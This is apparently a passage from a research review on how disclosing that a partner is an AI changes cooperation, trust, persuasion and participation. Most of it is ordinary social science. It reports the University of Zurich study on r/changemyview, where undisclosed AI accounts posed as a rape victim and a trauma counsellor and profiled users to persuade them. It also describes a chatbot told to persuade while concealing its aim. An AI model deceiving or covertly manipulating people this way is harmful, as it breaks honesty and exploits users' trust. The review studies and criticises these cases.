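| Cooperative AI | 16.9 | 6.3 | 68.2% | 66.5% |
| Selfish AI | 26.5 | 12.5 | 79.2% | 70.9% |

When partners were labelled human or AI, students cooperated significantly less with selfish and cooperative agents than with humans, but the difference for fair agents was not significant. Wang and colleagues conclude that a fair agent can overcome the machine penalty even when people know it is an AI. The evidence is too weak for that conclusion, because the interval for cooperation with the fair agent runs from 5 points above human pairs to 13 points below.

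Students trusted the cooperative agent but mostly failed to cooperate with it, breaking more than two-thirds of the promises they made to it. The agent never broke a promise, and students rated its trustworthiness at 2.4 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with 1.5 for the fair agent and −0.6 for other students.

Students cheated the fair agent less often even though they had slightly more to gain from it, so money doesn't explain why the agent did better. Defecting against a partner who always cooperates gains 10 points (80 instead of 70). Defecting after an agreement with the fair agent gained an average of 12, because that agent broke about 10% of its agreements.

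Wang and colleagues suggest that the fair agent seemed more like a person because it was willing to withhold cooperation, and so evoked the norms people follow with each other. Students who played with it also expected more of their fellow students to cooperate, and that expectation was the best predictor of their own choices. But they reported this expectation after the game, so it may have resulted from how they had played.

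A simpler explanation is that the students differed between cities. The fair agents played only in Xi'an, and the cooperative ones only in Taiyuan and Kunming. The labelled human pairs, the benchmark for the labelled fair agents, played in Kunming two months later. The 2.2-point shortfall is a cleaner comparison because the unlabelled fair agents and unlabelled human pairs both played in Xi'an, on consecutive days, but it provides little evidence about the effect of disclosure.

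Labels seem to widen the shortfall by 10.6 points for cooperative agents and 14 for selfish ones, but by only 1.6 for fair ones. Much of this seems to have come from how students treated each other. Students who knew their partners were human broke 45.2% of their promises, compared with 54.5% without labels, while the figure for cooperative agents hardly changed. One benefit of labelling AIs may be that it removes doubt about who is human. However, the labelled and unlabelled human pairs were in different cities, so this too needs a better test.

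Leaving the agents unlabelled also didn't hide them well. Afterwards, students who had played with AIs tended to disagree that their partners had been human, while those who had played with people tended to agree. A label would have had a larger effect if more students had mistaken the AIs for people.

There is still little evidence on AI partners that can talk. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) calls communication "almost entirely untested" in strategic games between people and AI. Its experiment uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma to compare AI partners that can't talk with ones that exchange messages before each game or before every round.

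### One labelled AI in a group of four

*Bounded Normative Equivalence*, first posted in January 2026, studies groups rather than pairs. Its 236 participants played ten rounds of the public goods game described above, in groups of three people and one bot. The bot contributed all 100 tokens every round, contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. The researchers labelled it as human in some groups and as AI in others.

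The researchers expected the AI label to reduce contributions, but it made no significant difference. Under both labels, people started by giving 40 to 50 tokens and drifted down to between 30 and 40. The AI label lowered contributions by an estimated 0.40 tokens, with a 90% interval from a decrease of 3.75 to an increase of 2.95. The result passed an equivalence test that the researchers had not preregistered, with a limit of 5 tokens, or 5% of what each player had to spend.

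Five tokens is a small share of the endowment but about 12% of a typical contribution of around 41 tokens. The analysis controlled for what players and their groups had contributed in the previous round. If the label made people give less in one round, that reduction became part of the baseline for the next and was no longer counted as an effect of the label. Judging by the model's other estimates, a loss of 3.75 tokens could build up to about 6 over several rounds, which exceeds the 5-token limit. The analysis also treated members of the same group as independent, which makes the interval somewhat too narrow. The experiment still rules out a collapse in cooperation, but it does not firmly rule out a loss of more than 5 tokens.

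Players saw only the group's total after each round, which matters more for group discussion. If the pot held 160 tokens, the AI might have put in 100 and the three people 20 each, or the AI might have put in nothing. Players couldn't reward a generous AI or punish a selfish one because they couldn't tell how much it had put in.

Even the bot's behaviour had little effect, as groups with a bot that gave nothing contributed about as much as groups with a bot that gave everything. If people didn't react to a difference of 100 tokens a round, it is unsurprising that they didn't react to whether the player was labelled human or AI. Mutzner and colleagues call the equivalence "bounded" for this reason, and suggest that label effects might return if people could see what the AI did.

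In a chat, every message has a name beside it, so members can ignore the AI, answer it or blame it for a bad suggestion, as in the discussions with ArgumentBot and the voice agent Lisa. In the bargaining game by Godazgar and colleagues, players could also see which opponent had the AI label, and there was a pay gap between labels. The null result in the public goods game is therefore a better guide to settings such as anonymous ratings or pooled votes than to conversation.

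A human majority may also have helped sustain cooperation. A player who withheld tokens to avoid benefiting an AI would also have hurt the two other people in the group. Mutzner and colleagues cite other research that found a machine penalty when players believed all their partners were machines.

### Norms about how to treat an AI

People in groups also judge how other members behave towards the AI. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues studied this in five experiments with 7,917 people (*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, 2023). One player, the helper, could share money with another who had none. A third could pay to punish a helper who didn't share. A fourth then saw what the helper or the punisher had done and decided how much money to entrust to that player. Bots could fill any of the first three roles.

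Helpers shared with 86% of human recipients but only 59% of bots, and observers' reactions gave them some reason to favour humans. Observers trusted helpers who shared with a bot about as much as those who shared with a human (63% of the available trust against 68%), but they were more lenient towards helpers who refused a bot (27% against 14%). Sharing therefore raised trust by 54 percentage points when the recipient was human and by only 36 when it was a bot. Helpers who refused a bot were also punished less often than those who refused a human (27% against 48%).

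A bot that shared with a human also earned less trust than a person who did the same (45 points compared with 54).

Makovi and colleagues attribute these gaps partly to uncertainty about norms. Observers who thought most people agreed on the right behaviour gave a larger boost in trust to players who followed it. In the last two experiments, telling people that a majority believed in helping reduced the difference in how they treated humans and bots, though only under certain conditions. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' advice to treat a bot like a human, which appealed to self-interest, had no such effect. Perhaps people respond more to learning what others approve of.

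The leniency seems at odds with the video calls in which participants were polite to Lisa because another person was watching. But people already have a norm against interrupting or snubbing someone in a meeting, and can extend it to an AI without thinking, whereas they have no comparable habit of giving money to software. People may therefore be polite to a labelled AI in a group discussion without being very loyal to it.

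### Spillover to human partners

The label may also affect people who never meet the AI. After the ten rounds with a program, Harrell and Traeger's participants played ten more with a new partner who really was human. In the first experiment, participants told their earlier partner was a bot had 52% lower odds of cooperating with the new one than those told it was human. For example, a player with a 70% chance of cooperating after playing with a supposed human would have about a 53% chance after playing with a supposed bot.

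This comparison controlled for how often each player cooperated in the first ten rounds. This probably makes the spillover look smaller than it was, because someone who cooperated often with a supposed bot is likely to be more cooperative by nature than someone who cooperated equally often with a supposed human.

Harrell and Traeger propose that people feel less empathy for a bot and carry that lower empathy into the next interaction. Suspicion could also contribute, since someone who has just played with a bot may doubt that the next partner is human. In the first experiment, both players in each new pair came from the same condition, so two people made wary by a bot could have reinforced each other's caution. The second experiment paired people regardless of their earlier partner, and Harrell and Traeger report a spillover across the two experiments.

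An earlier partner that played tit for tat, rather than choosing at random, also tripled the odds that people cooperated with the next person. Multiplying the two effects suggests that people cooperated more after a labelled bot that played tit for tat than after a supposed human who chose at random. A well-behaved AI could therefore more than offset the drop in cooperation caused by its label.

*Bounded Normative Equivalence* found no such spillover. Its participants finished with a single prisoner's dilemma. The researchers presented the partner as a member of the participant's old group, but it was a program that always cooperated. Participants who had played with a labelled AI cooperated about as often as the others. The experiment was much smaller, and the AI had been one member of a group instead of someone's only partner. A discussion group with one AI is more like that arrangement,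 except that its members can see what the AI does.

### Arguments and opinions

None of these games measures whether an AI changes anyone's mind about a question outside the game. Even in Wang and colleagues' experiment, the conversations were about which option to choose. The outcome was whether players kept their promises, which doesn't show whether they believed their partners, because a player can believe everything a partner says and still defect.

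Cooperation also requires a sacrifice. A player who chooses A gives up 10 points to benefit a partner who cooperates, and may see no reason to do that for a machine that can't enjoy the money. In a discussion, people can use an AI's argument without giving anything up, and it may help them. Someone who would cheat "Alex (AI Participant)" out of 60 points could therefore still repeat its point about rare symptoms.

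If people cooperate less with AI partners because they are willing to exploit them, that gives little reason to expect people to reject an AI's arguments in a discussion. Distrust is more likely to carry over to discussions, because someone who thinks an AI is selfish has reason to doubt its claims as well as its promises.

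## Surveys and rating studies of labelled AI

Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly whether they distrust an AI, rather than inferring it from what players do with their money in games. Surveys can also reach people who have not agreed to take part in a discussion. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) used a survey and found a clear AI penalty, in contrast to ArgumentBot's null result.

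### Who would join a discussion run by AI?

*Deliberation* is organised discussion of a public question, for example in a citizens' assembly or an online town hall. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,850 German adults from an online panel, using quotas to match the population on age, gender, region and education. They preregistered the design and analysis.

Each respondent read six short descriptions of tasks that help a discussion run, drawn at random from a set of 12. Three of the six assigned the task to AI and three to humans. One, for example, said that "AI tools" or, in the other version, "human moderators" can highlight key arguments. Other tasks included choosing participants, summarising contributions, checking facts and flagging disruptive behaviour. After each description, respondents rated from 1 to 7 how interested they would be in joining such a session.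 They also rated five statements about its quality, such as "I trust this process".

Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task (95% interval 0.26 to 0.34), a standardised effect of about 0.15. Expected quality was 0.29 points lower (0.26 to 0.32), a standardised effect of about 0.22. As a rough illustration of the drop in interest, if answers followed a bell curve and only people who answered 6 or 7 came, about 24% would attend the human-run session and 19.5% the AI-run one, nearly a fifth fewer.

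Respondents were especially hesitant about AI that summarised, highlighted or organised arguments, or that added up people's opinions. Researchers tend to see these as the most promising uses of AI in deliberation. Respondents saw little difference between AI fact-checkers and human ones.

None of the 12 tasks involved an AI arguing for its own position as a member of the group. The closest task had an AI play a role to present opposing views. The survey is therefore better evidence about an AI that runs a discussion than about one that joins it. It may also overstate the effect of disclosure, because ordinary invitations don't advertise "human moderators", and respondents who read both kinds of description within a few minutes could see what the researchers were comparing.

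The penalty depended heavily on what people already thought of AI. The table shows how the gap between AI-run and human-run sessions changed with each extra point on a seven-point attitude scale. Negative numbers mean a larger penalty.

| Respondent's attitude or experience | Interest in taking part | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Sees AI as risky | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| Sees AI as beneficial | +0.07 | +0.10 |
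| Thinks AI could have human traits, such as humour or morals | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Uses AI often | +0.03 | 0.00 |

All of these figures except the last are statistically significant. Together they imply that someone one standard deviation less favourable to AI than average on all four measures would show a penalty of about 0.77 points in interest. Someone one standard deviation more favourable than average on all four would prefer the AI-run session by about 0.17 points.

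General attitudes to technology did not affect the penalty. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch warn of a new "deliberative divide", because AI could deter different people from those usually kept out of politics by a lack of education or money.

### The people who never join

These respondents judged an imagined discussion, and expressing interest did not commit them to anything. Full-time workers reported more interest than other people, although the researchers had expected their lack of free time to reduce it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge that time may matter more when people actually have to give it up. They also argue that the survey resembles a real decision in one important way, because most people invited to an AI-run discussion will never have experienced one.

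Experiments on people who have already joined a discussion can't measure how many sceptics an AI notice kept away. Suppose a town council's online discussion would normally attract 100 people who are wary of AI and 100 who are not. If the council announces an AI moderator and 40 of the wary people don't join, the discussion loses a fifth of its participants, and the wary make up 37.5% of those left instead of half. Researchers who then varied the AI's label among the remaining 160 might find no effect, partly because many of the people most likely to react to it never joined.

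ArgumentBot's participants had already accepted a paid task and entered the chat when they saw the bot's name tag. Even if the tag made no difference to them, the same words in an invitation could have put other people off. That would be particularly damaging in a discussion like theirs, about AI in healthcare, because most of the people who stayed away would have argued for the same side. Researchers could measure this effect by adding the notice to a random half of the invitations and recording who turned up and what they said.

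People avoid AI to some extent when they have a real choice. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) reports three studies, with 543 people in total, in which participants imagined situations such as a father's sudden death and then chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI". Each deck held sympathetic replies from the source it named. Participants chose the human deck 57%, 58% and 62% of the time in the three studies. This is a mild preference, and in the first study a quarter of participants chose the AI deck most of the time. Avoiding a whole discussion is a bigger step than picking a different card, so these percentages are weak evidence of how many people would stay away from a discussion if a notice told them it included an AI.

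### When a label makes a text seem less accurate

Labels can also affect people who read the actual text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, tested this in mid-2024 with 3,861 British adults from a panel recruited by random sampling of postal addresses. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether or not they work, on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" and an AI icon.

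The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale and interest in learning more about the policy by 0.096 points on a four-point scale. Support for the policy was 0.022 points lower on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.616). The label also did not make people more concerned about misinformation in general.

The label's effects on accuracy and support probably differ, based on a rough calculation from the published figures. These imply a standard error of about 0.04 for each effect, so the difference of 0.141 points between them is roughly two and a half times its own standard error, with a p-value of about 0.01. The label could still have reduced support by as much as 0.11 points, equivalent to nearly 3 points on a 100-point scale.

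The more serious problem is that everyone read the article and nobody rated the policy beforehand, so there is no measure of how much the article changed people's views. If it changed few minds, the label could not have reduced its persuasiveness by much. Gallegos and colleagues tested messages that did persuade people, with or without an AI label. But the label didn't significantly lower the messages' perceived accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show that readers can rate a text lower and still find it just as persuasive. Their "expert AI model" may have seemed more reliable than plain ChatGPT.

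Part of the accuracy penalty may have come from unfamiliarity with generative AI. Before participants read the article, Wang and colleagues gave half of them a short explanation of generative AI and how news organisations use it. For this half, the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.08 points, compared with about 0.24 for the rest. At the time, 53% of those asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI, or weren't sure. The penalty may therefore be smaller now, although the researchers did not ask why the explanation helped.

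In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) studied 4,976 people in the US and UK. They found that an AI label made headlines seem less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Readers assumed that "AI-generated" headlines were written entirely by AI, not that they were false.

Labels affect some judgements of a text more than others. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled as AI 0.27 standard deviations less empathic and 0.28 less reliable than advice labelled as human, but equally easy to understand. It makes sense for readers to rely more on the source when judging reliability, because most can't check medical advice but can tell whether they understand it. Advice labelled as coming from a human working with AI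 was rated no better than advice labelled as AI alone.

### When a person admits using AI

Disclosing AI use can also lower trust in a human. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, studied people who disclose that they used AI for tasks ranging from communication and data analysis to art. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that people who disclosed using AI were consistently trusted less across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants in total.

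Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The drop in trust was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. Those who used AI were trusted even less when a third party exposed it.

All of this evidence concerns people who use AI, not an AI that takes part in a discussion itself. Schilke and Reimann explain the penalty by *legitimacy*, meaning whether someone's conduct seems proper. A manager who admits that ChatGPT wrote an employee's performance review may seem to have neglected her job. A participant labelled "Alex (AI Participant)" has no such duty, and nobody expects it to write its messages without AI.

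The findings apply more directly to group members who use AI to help them write, like some of those in the discussions run by Møller and colleagues. If a platform made members tag AI-assisted messages, the people who complied could lose trust. An organiser might also lose trust if members discovered an unannounced AI halfway through a discussion, perhaps more than if they had announced it at the start. The exposure result makes this plausible, but these experiments did not test it.

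### Comfort from a labelled AI

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak had people describe a difficult situation and then gave them a reply labelled as human or AI, regardless of who had written it. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than human replies did, but the AI label made them feel less heard. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that the two effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, so people felt equally heard by the AI and by humans.

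*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. AI wrote all the replies, but some were labelled as human. Participants found replies with the human label more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones in response to them. Even under the human label, people who suspected that AI had helped with a reply found it less empathic.

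The label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised shared feelings and care, which is a good reason to expect labels to matter more in supportive talk than in argument. "I'm so sorry, that must have hurt" is comforting largely because somebody means it, whereas the truth of a claim that AI can spot rare symptoms doesn't depend on who makes it. In a group, a label might therefore weaken an AI's reassurance to a nervous newcomer more than it weakens a neglected argument the AI raises.

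*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) offers some evidence against a penalty for labelling advice as AI-written. Participants rated AI-written relationship advice above human-written advice on overall quality and on two aspects of empathy, whichever label it carried. But 31% of them failed a recall check, so many may not have taken in the label. People can also prefer the AI's writing even when the label makes them respond to it less favourably, as in the experiment by Yin and colleagues.

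Believing that support comes from an AI can help. *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines* (Raveendhran and Foulk, 2026) reports six studies with 3,341 employed Americans on minor unpleasant experiences, such as rude remarks. People worried less about being judged when the support came from an AI than when it came from a human, and they felt better afterwards. An AI label can remove the fear of disapproval as well as the sense that someone cares. The fear is likely to fall less in a group, because the other members can still judge.

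### Why a lower rating need not mean less persuasion

One possible reason labels lower ratings but not persuasion is that many ratings are about the source. To judge whether advice is "reliable" or a process can be trusted, people have to consider who or what is behind it, which is the information a label gives. The medical study supports this, since its label affected ratings of reliability but not comprehensibility. *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result from Rae, in which disclosing AI use left trust in a text's quality unchanged but made its creator seem less qualified and less hard-working. These results explain the lower ratings, but neither includes a measure of persuasion, so they don't explain why persuasion doesn't fall too.

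People may also think less of a source or text and still accept its reasons. A reader might doubt that ChatGPT got every detail of the Welsh basic income trial right and still find the case for the policy convincing. This explanation has the most direct evidence: in the basic income experiment, the same readers rated the article as less accurate without clearly changing their support for the policy. The evidence would be stronger if the article had been shown to persuade people. Warning banners on a flattering chatbot produced much the same pattern in a conversation.

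The remaining explanation is that people react differently to an imagined AI and a real one. There is direct evidence for this too, but it comes from studies of emotional support. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' study chose the human deck more often. Yet in the first study they rated the AI's replies 0.89 points higher than the human ones on a seven-point scale, even though they knew who had written them. This gap was partly due to undergraduates writing the human replies, and it fell to about 0.2 points when the researchers used replies selected for quality. Raveendhran and Foulk found that people expected little empathy from an AI, and that real conversations with it exceeded expectations by more than conversations with humans did. This doesn't mean that people found the AI more empathic than a human, because low expectations are easy to exceed.

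Real contact does not necessarily remove the effect of a label either. In the friendship exercise run by Kleinert and colleagues, people felt closer to their partner by the end under both labels. Closeness rose by 1.03 points on a nine-point scale with the AI label and by 1.21 with the human label. The gap between the labels was about 0.27 points before the main questions and 0.45 afterwards. The growth in the gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign that 15 minutes of conversation closed it.

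There is less evidence about group discussion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch note that earlier research found people more satisfied with AI facilitation than with human facilitation after experiencing it, and suggest that their own respondents might have been more positive after trying it. But people who try AI facilitation may like it more to begin with, and the AI may have done the job better. A better test would ask people what they expect of an AI-run discussion, pay them to attend regardless of their answer, assign the label at random, and ask them again afterwards.

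## Bots on live platforms

Payment keeps sceptics in a study, but they can leave a live platform at any time. In field studies, researchers can record when a customer hangs up on a sales bot, a forum member ignores one, or a moderator bans one. But they have less control over who sees a label and what people believe about unlabelled accounts.

### Hanging up on a known bot

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, ran an early field test of disclosure with more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. They randomly assigned each customer to receive a scripted sales call from a voice bot or a human worker. Leeuwis reports in *Are Chatbots Catching Up To Human Salesmen?* that the callers offered a loan renewal to borrowers with good repayment records, and that 97% of customers did not recognise the bot as a machine.

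Without disclosure, the bot sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself as a bot at the start of the call, the purchase rate fell by 79.7%.

Much of that fall came from people leaving. Leeuwis reports that more than 56% of customers hung up after the disclosure, and that the purchase rate is calculated over all calls. If nobody hung up early on the undisclosed bot, and the people who left would have bought as often as those who stayed, hang-ups alone would have cut purchases to about 44% of their original level. Purchases fell to 20.3% of that level, so on these assumptions customers who stayed on the line bought less than half as often (20.3/44, or 46%) as customers who didn't know about the bot.

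Luo and colleagues also found that the drop remained after they accounted for hang-ups. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Still, hang-ups explain more of the lost sales than this reaction does.

Disclosure reduced sales less when it came later. When the bot identified itself only after the customer had decided whether to buy, it sold almost as well as it did with no disclosure, because the notice came too late to affect the decision unless the customer then cancelled.

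People who learn that a caller is a bot may also realize that the call is a mass sales pitch, which is a good reason to hang up regardless of their opinion of AI. The 79.7% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much less people would listen to an AI in a discussion they had chosen to join.

A newer field experiment found a much smaller penalty for disclosure. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026), a voice bot called 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform. Disclosing at the start of the call that the caller was a bot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. Adding filler words and interjections to the bot's speech raised response rates by about 6% and made conversations about 25% longer.

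People may have become more used to bots between the two experiments, and Luo and colleagues found a smaller penalty for disclosure among customers with experience of AI. But the experiments also measured different outcomes, purchases in one and responses in the other, and a driver looking for work has more reason to listen to a dispatcher than a borrower has to listen to a loan offer.

Leaving a group discussion because of a labelled AI also means leaving the other people in it, so a participant might stay and ignore the AI instead.

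### Awards from a person or a bot

In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) gave users of the discussion site Reddit small awards from accounts that looked like either a person or a bot. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they selected 2,442 recent posts and comments that fairly inexperienced users had written in 12 general-interest subreddits (topic forums), such as r/books and r/personalfinance. They avoided politics and other sensitive topics.

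They randomly assigned each contribution to one of nine conditions, with 263 to 275 contributions in each. The control group got no award, while in the other eight conditions the contribution received a badge worth $1 and its writer received a short message. The message opened with either "Hi, Reddit stranger" or "I'm a bot, beep boop", and the account's name and picture matched. It gave one of four reasons for the award: the writer's logic, the writer's empathy, the writer's moral integrity, or that the post had won "today's lottery". The same automated procedure ran both kinds of account, so the messages differed only in the stated identity and the reason.

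Recipients were significantly more likely to send a private reply, usually a friendly thank-you, when the account giving the award appeared to be human. That account received fewer replies when it gave a lottery as the reason for the award than when it gave logic or moral integrity, which suggests that people read the messages. The difference between human and bot accounts is the experiment's clearest effect of identity, but it is not necessarily an AI penalty, because someone may be just as pleased with a bot's award and see no point in thanking software. People were polite to the voice agent Lisa while a human partner was watching, but no one else sees a private message.

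An earlier experiment on Reddit had found that awards encourage people to contribute more, but these awards did not. Over the next 12 hours, only four differences from the control group were statistically significant:

| Award | Outcome | Change relative to no award | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot, lottery | Number of contributions | Lower | 0.027 |
| Bot, lottery | Total words written | Lower | 0.009 |
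| Bot, lottery | Positive tone | Lower | 0.037 |
| Human, moral integrity | Votes on later contributions | Higher | 0.048 |

The first three results are the opposite of what Oda and colleagues predicted. They expected a bot to have more influence when it gave logic or a random draw as its reason than when it praised empathy or morals, because people see machines as rational and impartial. The lottery message may have discouraged people because it implied that nobody had read their post, or because an unexpected lottery win announced by a bot looks like spam.

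Any effect is small. The published test statistics imply that the activity of a randomly chosen recipient of the bot's lottery award would hold up better than that of a randomly chosen person in the control group about 45% of the time, counting ties as half. With no effect, the figure would be 50%.

It may also be due to chance. Eight kinds of award and nine outcomes make 72 comparisons with the control group. At the usual 5% threshold, about 3.6 would be significant on average even if the awards did nothing, and the researchers found four. They had planned to correct for multiple comparisons but reported uncorrected p-values after seeing the surprising results. Correcting the strongest result for only the eight comparisons on that outcome would raise its p-value from 0.009 to about 0.07.

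Even if the effect is real, it might have little to do with the bot label. The researchers report no significant difference in activity between people who got the lottery award from the bot and those who got it from the human account. People may have disliked hearing from a bot or receiving an award they hadn't earned.

The awards also had little effect on how other users responded to recipients' later contributions. Those contributions drew more votes when the human account had praised the recipient for moral integrity, but Oda and colleagues note that this result disappears with stricter tests. They found no other evidence that awards increased votes or replies.

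An award makes no claim that the recipient could accept or reject, so the experiment is limited as evidence about how people respond to arguments. Other users could see the badge, but only the recipient could see who had sent it, so the others could not react to a bot. Oda and colleagues considered adding a public comment written by GPT-4 to each award but found the comments too generic and repetitive. The experiment still suggests that people may be less inclined to answer a bot. If that carries over to discussion, a labelled AI's argument could draw fewer direct replies even if people took it just as seriously.

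### Arguing under an AI label

*Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a trial in which an AI account, @SUSleuth, posted arguments in the comments on YouTube videos about diet culture and the "manosphere", a group of online communities focused on men and often hostile to feminism. Its profile described it as an AI agent that fact-checked videos and aimed to start constructive debates.

Some of its comments received likes and replies that agreed. Others led to back-and-forth arguments, so at least some people will debate with a labelled AI without being paid to. The researchers thought it highly likely that the label put other users off, but they had no unlabelled account for comparison, and people who saw the label and scrolled on would have left no record.

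YouTube also removed many of the account's first comments. The researchers suspected that links in the comments or the account's disclosure that it was a bot had triggered YouTube's spam filter. If the disclosure was the cause, it reduced the AI's influence by keeping readers from seeing the comments, without changing how anyone responded to them.

### Undisclosed debaters on r/changemyview

Undisclosed AI accounts can also fail to reach an audience. Ho (2025), in *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, reports that University of Zurich researchers started with 34 undisclosed accounts on the subreddit r/changemyview. Within two weeks, 21 had been "shadow-banned" (other users could no longer see their posts), while the other 13 continued.

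On r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The original poster can award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers posted AI-written comments from accounts that appeared human. One account posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' own summary, reports how often three kinds of AI comment earned deltas. Comments tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI had inferred from their posting history, earned deltas 18% of the time. Comments based only on the post earned them 17% of the time, and comments from a model trained on past successful comments earned them 9% of the time. Human comments earned them 3% of the time.

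The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but dropped the posts that were later deleted, leaving 478. This might have inflated the rates if unpersuaded posters were more likely to delete their posts. Even if no comment on a deleted post had earned a delta, the rates would be roughly 8%, 8% and 4%. The comparison with humans is also uneven, because the AI system wrote 16 candidate replies for each post and selected the best, while the human figure includes direct replies of every quality.

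All three kinds of comment hid the fact that an AI wrote them, and many, such as the personal stories in the Thanksgiving threads, would have seemed implausible under an AI label. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed an identity in the first person and 65% appealed to personal experience. Without such claims, the AI might receive fewer deltas even if readers had no objection to AI as such.

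### The reaction to late disclosure

The researchers told the subreddit's moderators about the experiment on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told users on 26 April, in a post that listed the accounts used. By then, the earliest conversations were about five months old.

The moderators said they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. They complained to the university and asked it to block publication, arguing that publishing would encourage other researchers to do the same. One of them, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that he felt violated and that the forum had been "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas".

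Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. Reddit also banned the accounts.

The university was less critical at first. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes its reply to the moderators, which called the risks "minimal" and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate given the importance of the insights. The moderators said the university had also given the lead researcher a formal warning. Its ethics committee had earlier given the team nonbinding advice to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. After the public reaction, the committee said it planned to review studies more strictly and to consult online communities before experiments.

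The researchers at first defended the secrecy, saying disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible" and that they had checked every comment for harm. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that they later offered a "full and deeply felt apology", decided not to publish the results and stopped using the data.

This reaction is strong evidence that people can object to an AI they had failed to notice, but it doesn't show how they would have responded to a labelled one. They were also objecting to invented trauma, profiling, rule-breaking and research without consent. Human researchers posing as rape victims would have angered people too. The forum has 3.8 million users, and the roughly 1,500 comments under the moderators' post came from people who chose to respond.

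The reaction also raises the possibility that late disclosure damages trust between people. Sara Gilbert, research director at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether users would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. One Retraction Watch reader argued that a comment's effect depends on its words, especially on a forum where everyone uses a pseudonym. But another said that if such AI accounts became common, "I at least would become unpersuadable".

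If many people felt that way, a hidden AI that won one argument could make it harder for everyone to win later ones. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing how often human comments earned deltas before and after 26 April, though other changes on the forum could also affect that rate. They could also ask people who had awarded a delta to an AI whether they still held their new view after learning it was an AI.

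### Who sees a label on a live platform

PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026) reports that Reddit's chief executive announced an "[App]" label for accounts that use automation in permitted ways. The announcement came in a March 2026 post, "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". According to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026), the labels would begin to appear on account profiles on 31 March, more than two months after Oda and colleagues finished collecting data.

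With a platform-wide label, researchers can study far more conversations than in any experiment, but comparing labelled and unlabelled accounts won't isolate the label's effect. Permitted bots often do different jobs from human users, such as posting rules or moderating comments. Covert AI accounts like those from Zurich would have no label, so the comparison would count some AIs as humans.

Researchers also can't tell from activity records whether a reader noticed or believed a label. Oda and colleagues could confirm that a recipient had seen an award only if the recipient replied, and Reddit changed how it notified people about awards halfway through the experiment. Someone who doesn't answer a labelled bot may have rejected it because it was a bot, found its comment dull or never seen the comment.

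## What the notice says and how it is shown

Reddit's "[App]" tag marks an account as automated but does not show what its owner wants from a discussion. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr compared a plain AI notice with one that also disclosed the AI's purpose. In the last week of July 2026, 1,500 UK adults each discussed one of 60 policies with the same chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. Its instructions were to win support for the policy with facts and evidence, without revealing that it was trying to persuade.

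A third of the participants saw no notice. Another third saw a card for at least ten seconds before the chat, with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that their partner was a chatbot and not a person. A banner with the same message then stayed on screen. For the remaining third, the card also gave the position the chatbot would argue for, quoted its instructions, and disclosed that it had been told to hide its aim. Their banner read "this AI chatbot is instructed to change your opinion".

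### Disclosing what the AI is for

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 with no notice, 13.1 with the AI notice and 6.3 with the intent notice. After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the AI notice changed persuasion by 0.06 points, with a 90% interval from −1.97 to 2.08. That interval is well within the equivalence limit of 3.7 points that the researchers had set in advance. It would also fit within a limit of 2.1, so the notice is unlikely to have removed more than about a sixth of the chatbot's effect.

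This is strong evidence that an AI notice has little effect on people who already know they are dealing with an AI, as 98% of the participants without a notice did. It doesn't show what effect a notice would have when people can't tell, as in the groups run by Yan and colleagues.

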